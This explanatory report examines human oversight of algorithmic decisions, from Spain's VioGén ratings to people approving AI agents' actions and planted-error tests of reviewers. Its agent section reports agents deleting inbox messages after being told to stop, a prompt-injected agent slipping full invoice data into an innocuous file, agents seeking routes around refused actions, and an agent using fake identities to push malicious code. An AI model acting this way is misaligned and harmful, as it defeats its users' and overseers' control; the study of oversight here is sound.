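Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a rating from no risk to extreme risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police used to check discreetly on women with the lowest ratings from time to time. If a woman had the highest rating, they could give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements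 or guard her home. The rating also went to the prosecutors and judges who would handle her case.

Police officers can change a VioGén risk rating, but they kept it about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The same article, which originally appeared in The New York Times, reports that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

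These deaths do not prove that the officers deferred too readily. If most women receive low ratings, many of the women killed will have had low ratings even when the system predicts risk fairly well. About 14% of the women rated low-risk reported further harm, and an officer might have had no way of telling which ones would.

The 95% does limit how much the officers could have corrected:

highest possible detection rate = override rate / error rate

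If a tool gets 10% of its ratings wrong and officers change only 5% of all ratings, they catch at most half of the errors, even if every change is right. VioGén's true error rate is unknown. To judge the officers, the ministry would need to compare outcomes for women whose ratings officers changed with those of similar women whose ratings officers kept.

Outsiders can't easily do this. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has rarely let academics use VioGén's data. Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of technology, offered the ministry a free internal audit and eventually carried out an external one without its help. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35% of women knew their rating. A woman who doesn't know she has been wrongly rated low-risk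 has little chance to challenge the rating.

The 95% figure predates the major overhaul that the government announced in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), so it does not describe how police use the current version, VioGén 2. López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reports that the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the new version in October 2026 because it rated only 1% of active cases as high or extreme risk. The 1% figure does not prove the system wrong without an estimate of how many women were really in such danger.

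On 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment that will cover digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it. These additions may improve the ratings but will not show whether officers can tell when a rating is wrong.

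### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments should stop relying on human reviewers to make their algorithms safe. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot do what any of these rules ask.

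The power to override can make decisions worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants before trial when an algorithm advised releasing them. Judges also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Under a rule that merely encouraged overrides, these decisions would count as successful oversight.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one defendant's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this position is contradictory. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court's doubts about its accuracy still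 matter.

Oversight rules can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the police investigation, and the chief said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use an unreliable system in a city with a large Black population, even though it was known to perform worse on Black faces. As with Uber's safety operator, punishing the last person to act left the decisions of more powerful people largely unaddressed.

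Green makes a strong argument against treating a reviewer's signature as proof of safety, but a weaker one against review itself, and he does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. His criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions as they arise. Having an analyst who studies thousands of decisions and can get the tool withdrawn would address much of this criticism.

### Proof before use

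Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. It would first write a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be ruled out however accurate they were. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
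|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

The report would also have to present evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a public review.

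The Allegheny study is the obvious counterevidence. Green cites it as an exception to the general pattern, while De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let reviewers contradict a tool. The two positions are close, since Green would allow human review where research supports it. But the county learned how its screeners handled wrong scores only because the tool went wrong while in use. Under Green's rule, the county would have needed some evidence before it used the tool.

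An agency could get that evidence by asking its screeners to decide old cases with and without the tool, including some with deliberately wrong scores, and comparing their decisions. This would be safe for families, though staff may behave differently when no child is at risk. A limited trial on real cases could follow. Green's public review would need to allow such trials, because agencies could not otherwise collect evidence from real work.

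Another objection, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raised about fairness in hiring, is that there is no agreed right answer. An agency can recalculate a faulty score, but when people cannot agree on what counts as an error, the agency cannot show that its reviewers catch errors and should not promise the public that they will.

It may also be possible to make reviewers better. Green considers this an open question and calls cognitive forcing promising, although the later heart-sounds experiment with doctors did not support it. He replies that even perfect reviewers would not justify a tool that is unjust when it works as intended. He is right, but that is a reason to ban such tools rather than to give up on reviewers of acceptable ones.

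### Why the screeners did better

The clearest difference is that a screener could compare the score with the call and with correct records, whereas the recruiters and lenders saw only the details that the AI had used. They could disagree with its judgement but had no other information to base the disagreement on, which makes their role a fairly pure case of Bainbridge's "impossible task".

Reviewers probably need more than independent information. Spanish officers kept nearly every rating even though they speak to the woman herself. They may have lacked the time or confidence to disagree, or most of the ratings may have been reasonable. The screeners also had the advantage of long practice at making the decision unaided.

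Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on the kind of error. A screener can notice that the algorithm missed a child-welfare history because the history is in the file. A reviewer can see a small penalty for being Italian on the screen and still take it for a legitimate prediction, especially if the reviewer's pay depends on predicting well. Screeners also served the hotline's purpose when they corrected a score that was too low, whereas some of the professionals saw a conflict between fairness and their employer's interests.

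No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the hotline and the experiment differed in many other ways. Researchers could test the effect of the records directly by giving screeners old hotline cases with planted errors. Half of the screeners could open the family's records, and the other half could see only the information the tool had used. The difference in their detection rates would show how much the records help screeners catch errors.

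## People who approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write software or do office work can edit a company's files, run commands and send messages. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, where the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. In an experiment, 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them.

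### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent can usually read files without asking. Before it deletes a folder, the program that runs it shows the command and waits. The developer can allow the command once, allow it and all later commands of that type, or refuse. Refusing blocks only that action, and the agent may try another way to reach the same goal. The developer has to interrupt the agent to halt it.

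An agent reliably pauses for approval only if software enforces the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

Even an enforced prompt may not show what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that is supposed to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have no reason to refuse without knowing what the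 agent put in the file several steps earlier.

### How often people approve, interrupt or switch off the prompts

Much of the public usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. As with the VioGén ratings, a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Users seem to consider bigger decisions more carefully, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, though some may have preferred a different plan.

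Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervised agents differently as they gained experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would move the user from in the loop to on the loop.

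That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the data do not show how often an interruption prevented harm. People also seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. An AI model made these classifications without access to any later review.

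Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about agents' permission requests. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three-quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

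*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code, so a later code review would miss it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the result gives little reason to think that awareness alone makes people careful.

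### How many harmful actions people catch

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

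This decline looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly approving an agent's requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers.

The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

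Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees that constant approval does not work, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

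Two smaller experiments found that people did much better:

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they saw | Harmful or unrequested actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | The command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | A short description | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 other volunteers | The action's combined consequences | 76% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | A plain description of every action | 60% |

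Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study went beyond what the user had asked for. Anyone facing that many bad requests has good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, is closer to ordinary work, although its testers had no project of their own to lose.

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays. The best one stated the consequence of the proposed action together with the earlier steps, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. A second group saw the same facts as a chronological log and refused 67.5% of harmful requests. The difference between this result and the best display's could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best display and 16 with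 the short description. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

Yan's participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Some set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group felt as much in control as the other participants, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

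Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Letting it read the user's private messages is harder to defend, and about a third of those asked to approve every action did so.

### How supervising agents wears people out

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents exhaust the people who supervise them. The user wants to finish a job and must also judge whether each step towards it is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. When the agent rarely needs correcting, the user stops following its work and is poorly prepared to step in.

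*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a script that didn't indicate what the script would do.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue, following Bainbridge, that supervising agents erodes the skill needed to supervise them. This part of their case is less certain. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students could finish programming tasks with an agent without understanding the code. This casts doubt on whether they could supervise the agent, but a session of about two hours is too short to show that anyone lost a skill they already had. The evidence on doctors who use AI in colonoscopy is mixed.

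Mitchell and colleagues add that tired supervisors could make agents worse. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful. The warning is reasonable, but they do not show this happening.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs the user's authorisation. They also disagree with those who expect better displays to solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes attention too and no display prevents fatigue in a long session. Results from Hossain and colleagues support both sides, since a better display helped a lot, but people still approved 24% of harmful requests in a session of only 12 decisions.

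### Which remedies have been tested on agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and psychology, and call for studies of how well they work on agents. Tests on agents cover only some of them:

| Remedy | What it involves | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at chosen points | Confirming risky steps, answering a probing question, or recording a view before seeing the agent's | Confirmation stops some harmful actions; the other two appear untested |
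| Limits set in advance | Defining what the agent may do without approval | Yan found that rules written by users blocked less than approving every action |
| Automated checks | Having software screen actions | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment |
| Better displays | Directing attention to what matters | Fewer harmful approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues |
| Batch review | Reviewing a finished piece of work as a whole | Apparently untested |
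| Monitoring the reviewer | Tracking review times and refusals, and planting errors | Anthropic measured people this way, but did not test whether it keeps them alert |
| Fatigue training | Teaching people to notice when their attention flags | Apparently untested |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Limiting time on the task and sharing it | Apparently untested |
| Preserved practice | Regularly doing the work without AI | Apparently untested |
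| Separate roles | Choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval | Apparently untested |

Most of the tested remedies are software features, which a developer can compare in an afternoon, while rotating reviewers and preserving their practice would take months to evaluate. Both may still be worth trying, but with rotation, a colleague who takes over a long-running agent must first work out what it has been doing, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before a shift. Tracking review times is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge staff.

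Separate roles are the hardest safeguard to reconcile with how people use agents, because the person who answers the approval prompts is normally the one who wants the job finished. A company could have someone else approve changes to its live systems, but not every command on every developer's computer.

### Amazon's criticism

According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in 2026 that people asked to approve one action after another start well but are "pretty quickly" doing a poor job. He compared them to emergency nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real one after weeks of false alarms.

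Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record which employee it acted for. This puts responsibility on the person who decided how much freedom to give the agent, which is fairer than blaming a reviewer for the 200th request they approved that day.

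But knowing whose agent deleted a database does not restore it. To prevent such deletions, Amazon relies on the other part of its approach, which is to restrict what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and a further policy narrows these to the current task. Brandwine warned that an agent refused permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. He said explaining the reason for a refusal gave much better results. The article includes no figures for any of this, so Amazon's alternative is less well supported than its criticism, which has support from other people's experiments.

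### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a serious attempt by an AI agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents with open internet access on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

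The maintainer also had help from a student who had warned them about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Outsiders can examine a proposed change to a public project, but a developer alone with an approval prompt has nobody to warn them.

The maintainer was also in a better position than most people who approve agents' actions. The agent was not working for the maintainer, who lost nothing by refusing, and the code could wait. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation of roles. One success cannot show how often such reviewers catch harmful code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within an hour, although nobody at AISI had been approving the agent's steps. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, let their test continue after an early alert in the weeks before the Hugging Face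 break-in.

### Every action, or only the consequential ones

The time that approval takes depends on how many actions reach the person:

minutes of review per hour = actions per hour × share sent for approval × seconds per review / 60

Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds. A careful review takes 33 seconds, the median time with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| What the person approves | Reviews per hour | Minutes of review per hour |
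|---|---|---|
| Every action | 120 | 66 |
| The 16% left after sandboxing | 19 | 11 |
| One action in ten | 12 | 7 |
| Only irreversible actions (0.8%) | About 1 | About half a minute |

Carefully approving every action would take more than the hour, so the person must either rush or slow the agent down. The second row uses a figure from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing (confining the agent to an isolated area where it can act freely) cut prompts by 84%. The last row uses Anthropic's estimate of how many actions by agents built on its models appear irreversible. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is too narrow, because an agent can also do a lot of damage that somebody could eventually undo.

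Fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. A third group in Yan's experiment saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 54% of the seven, compared with 60% for the people who reviewed all 18 actions. Both sessions took only a couple of minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of asking less often.

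Selective approval also fails whenever the automated check misses a dangerous action, because the person never sees it. The check missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's 52 real cases. At that rate, someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions when asked to approve every action would need to catch only 16.4% of the ones they still see to do as well (0.136 / 0.83). Someone who catches 60% would need to catch 72%. Selective approval is therefore riskier for the few people who read their prompts than for those who click through them.

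For most work, it is better to confine the agent, let it take harmless actions freely and have the software block dangerous ones by default. Asking the user about every flagged action would weaken the check, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions the model had correctly flagged. Auto mode already works roughly this way. It blocks the action and usually lets the agent look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

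Some actions still need a person's full attention, such as sending confidential files outside the company or changing a live database. For these actions, the approval prompt should describe the consequences, including those of earlier steps, and where possible go to someone who does not need the job finished. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

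## Detecting automation bias among working reviewers

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors by planting known errors in their work. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. The override rate is easier to collect, but it measures only how often reviewers disagree with the system, not whether they are right to.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

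Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Anna and Ben each review all 1,000.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Errors caught | 20 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 45 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 10% |

If each of Ben's 15 mistaken overrides turns a correct output into a wrong one, he leaves 60 errors, 10 more than there would be without any review.

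Checking the 20 overrides would expose Ben, since only a quarter of them were justified. But the same check would miss a reviewer who overrode two glaring errors and let the other 48 through, because both overrides would be right despite a detection rate of 4%.

The monitor could instead recheck a random sample of the outputs that the reviewers accepted, but few of these are wrong (3.1% of Anna's and 4.6% of Ben's). The monitor would need to recheck about 2,500 outputs from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two rates. About 30 planted errors per reviewer would be enough to tell a detection rate of 40% from one of 10%.

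A reviewer's low detection rate for AI errors does not by itself prove automation bias. The reviewer may have deferred to the system, or the cases may have been so hard that she would have got them wrong alone. To tell these apart, the monitor also needs to know how she judges cases without the AI's output.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it.

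Airports do this partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. ASIS's *Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007) describes a hospital study in which searchers missed 7% of threats when half the images contained one, and 16% when a tenth did, which is still far more often than real bombs appear.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues give the fullest public account of how threat image projection works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), which analyses four years of records from a European airport. The airport's X-ray machines drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Most of the images were of bombs, and the libraries showed every item from four angles. The software inserted a randomly chosen image at a random position in 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the tests but not which bags would contain one. The airport replaced at least a tenth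 of the images every year. In Britain, the contractor QinetiQ creates the fictional items, as described in its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, and the Department for Transport lists the approved library in *Threat image projection library software*.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener must examine the same bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener who misses a fictional item also gets a message.

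Airports and regulators often add up the scores every six months. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain, and at many airports they must pass a test before returning to screening. Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the scores. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes daily tests that the agency used to assess individual officers and plan their training.

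One early American project came closer to AI oversight. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a plan to test operators who worked with an automated explosives detector. The machine cleared most harmless bags by itself and sent suspicious ones to an operator, who decided whether the alarm was real. A bomb planted among the alarms would show whether the operator trusted the machine too little and dismissed a true warning. Because operators never saw the bags the machine cleared, the test could not measure whether they would catch a bomb it had missed.

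The screeners that Buser and colleagues studied used machines without automatic explosives detection, so they had no automated result to defer to. The airport research therefore shows how well planted targets measure and improve people's searching. It is an inference that they would work as well on people who review an AI's conclusions.

### Detection, false alarms and vigilance

Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence, from four experiments in which students searched for a rare letter among similar shapes. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. In the third experiment, for example, their detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms did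 not increase, but they were so rare in this simple task that the experiments are weak evidence about harder ones.

That experiment also tracked the students' eyes. With planted targets, they failed to look at the real target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. The planted targets had primed them for certain shapes, so they looked in better places. They did not look at more items or take longer before deciding that a display was empty.

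This priming limits the benefit. When students had to look for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. A bank that planted only arithmetic slips in its credit-scoring tool's output might make its loan officers good at finding those slips but no better at noticing that the tool penalises applicants for taking maternity leave.

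The last experiment tested whether students needed to be told about the targets they had missed. Planted targets helped even without this feedback. Students who received feedback were more accurate overall (75% against 68%), but their advantage was about as large in the part of the experiment without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed in ability. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, which is sensible because a reviewer who misses a planted error learns nothing from it unless told about it.

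Evidence from airports is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. American performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check the size of the effect there.

Airports can also use planted images to find when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how performance changes over that time. A bank could run the same check by comparing the share of planted errors its loan officers catch in the first and fourth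 hours of a shift.

Reviewers can achieve a high detection rate by raising too many alarms. A screener who raises the alarm at every second bag will catch many fictional bombs but cause long queues. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin-baggage screeners raised alarms on 0% to 19% of ordinary bags. Some of those alarms were justified, because passengers do pack forbidden items, so the figure is not a true false-alarm rate. Screeners of hold luggage work away from the passengers, and the software can show them complete images of fictional bags, half of them harmless. Any alarm on a harmless bag is certainly false. A monitor of AI review likewise needs a set of outputs known to be correct, to see how often reviewers reject them.

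### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 40%. The uncertainty is roughly:

95% interval = rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number planted)

If a reviewer catches 40% of 40 planted errors, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the reviewer's true catch rate could be from about 25% to 55%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted errors.

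A reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day, one of which contains a planted error, would take eight weeks to see 40 planted errors and about a year and a half to see 370. A team of ten would see 370 in less than eight weeks. Planted errors are therefore much more useful for measuring how a team is doing, or whether a new screen layout has helped, than for ranking the team's members.

Airports face the same problem when they compare screeners. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. It rises with the number of test items according to a standard formula:

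new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 125 planted images to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. They needed 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when scores have consequences for individuals, and 481 to reach 0.9. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

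Easy tests make this worse. As the average score rose over the four years, the screeners became harder to tell apart, and in the final six months it took 189 images to reach 0.7. More than half of the screeners had not seen that many. Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier found the same contrast. Cabin-baggage screeners almost all scored highly, and their scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. For hold-baggage screeners, who had harder images, the correlation was 0.94 over 16 months.

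A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average screener and a good one) had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. An organisation can use planted errors to compare reviewers and track whether a team is improving, but it should expect the true detection rate to be lower than the score.

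### Planted errors in AI review

The largest recent test of this kind on reviewers of AI is Anthropic's experiment on approving an agent's commands. Each tester was given only one planted error, so the experiment could measure how well the group caught errors but not how well any individual did. It also does not show what happens when an organisation plants errors in live work for months.

Others, including the EDPS, recommend testing reviewers with deliberately wrong outputs but report no results. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, advises inserting known wrong outputs into reviewers' queues and calls this the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how often doctors detect deliberately wrong AI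 suggestions. Their concern, which they present as a hypothesis to test, is that a fluent AI-written account of a case may shape a doctor's thinking before the doctor has formed any view.

Some organisations may already plant errors to test their reviewers without publishing the results, because companies have little reason to disclose that their reviewers miss most of the errors. Regulators could ask organisations for these results.

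### Three other ways to check a reviewer

Kovrr goes too far in calling planted errors the only direct test, because a monitor can also learn a good deal from real cases.

| Measure | What the monitor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors the reviewer catches | Covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Which real errors the reviewer missed | Somebody has to do the work twice |
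| Recorded first judgement | How often the reviewer gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Takes time, and someone must later establish the right answer |
| Review time | Whether the reviewer could have read the case | A slow review can still be careless |

In a blind second review, a colleague should see neither the reviewer's decision nor the AI's output. If both people see the output, both may defer to it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Suppose Anna has reviewed 1,000 cases containing 50 errors. A colleague reviews the same cases blind and finds 30 of the errors, 12 of which Anna also caught. Anna's estimated detection rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and the monitor can calculate this without knowing the total number of errors. The estimate will be too high if some errors are much easier to catch than others, since both people will tend to catch the easy ones.

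This method can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, but it is expensive. Rechecking a tenth of Anna's cases would be affordable but would cover only about five errors, so the monitor would have to combine results from many reviewers or several months. According to Becker and colleagues, having two people search has a mixed record of catching rare targets in the first place.

The best evidence of automation bias is a reviewer's own judgement, recorded before she sees the AI's output. Suppose Anna records hers for every case. Of the 30 errors she missed, she might have judged 15 correctly and then given way to the AI, and got the other 15 wrong from the start. The first 15 point to automation bias, while the others point to a lack of skill or information, which a warning about automation bias would not fix. Writing down a first view may not improve her decisions, as the heart-sounds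 experiment with doctors suggests, but it still gives the monitor this record. Xu and colleagues want a similar comparison in research, with one group doing the task before any AI has framed it.

Reviewers who give their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer may not try hard if they know that answer is coming. The monitor could discourage this by withholding the AI's output in a few randomly chosen cases, so that the reviewer's own judgement is sometimes final.

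Review time is the easiest measure to collect because most systems already record it. Kovrr suggests comparing the median time per decision with the time needed to read the case, which could expose a loan officer who confirms 40 rejections in 20 minutes. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful review, since an officer who takes four minutes over a file may be on the phone, and the students in the eye-tracking experiment found more targets without spending longer on empty displays. Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not cure their tendency to miss rare targets. A compulsory minimum review time may therefore delay decisions without improving reviews much.

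Kovrr also recommends comparing override rates between reviewers and over time. Big differences between reviewers who handle similar cases are worth investigating. But Kovrr treats a falling override rate as a sign of automation bias, and the rate would also fall if the provider had fixed the system's most common mistakes.

### When staff recognise the tests

Reviewers who can tell a planted error from a real one may start looking for the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third looked unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those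 with bags.

The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed some of the same images to 83 other screeners and found that a fictional item was easier to detect if it lay at an odd angle to everything else. They estimate that without this flaw, which affected about one image in six, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The estimate does not cover implausible hiding places, so the total effect could be larger.

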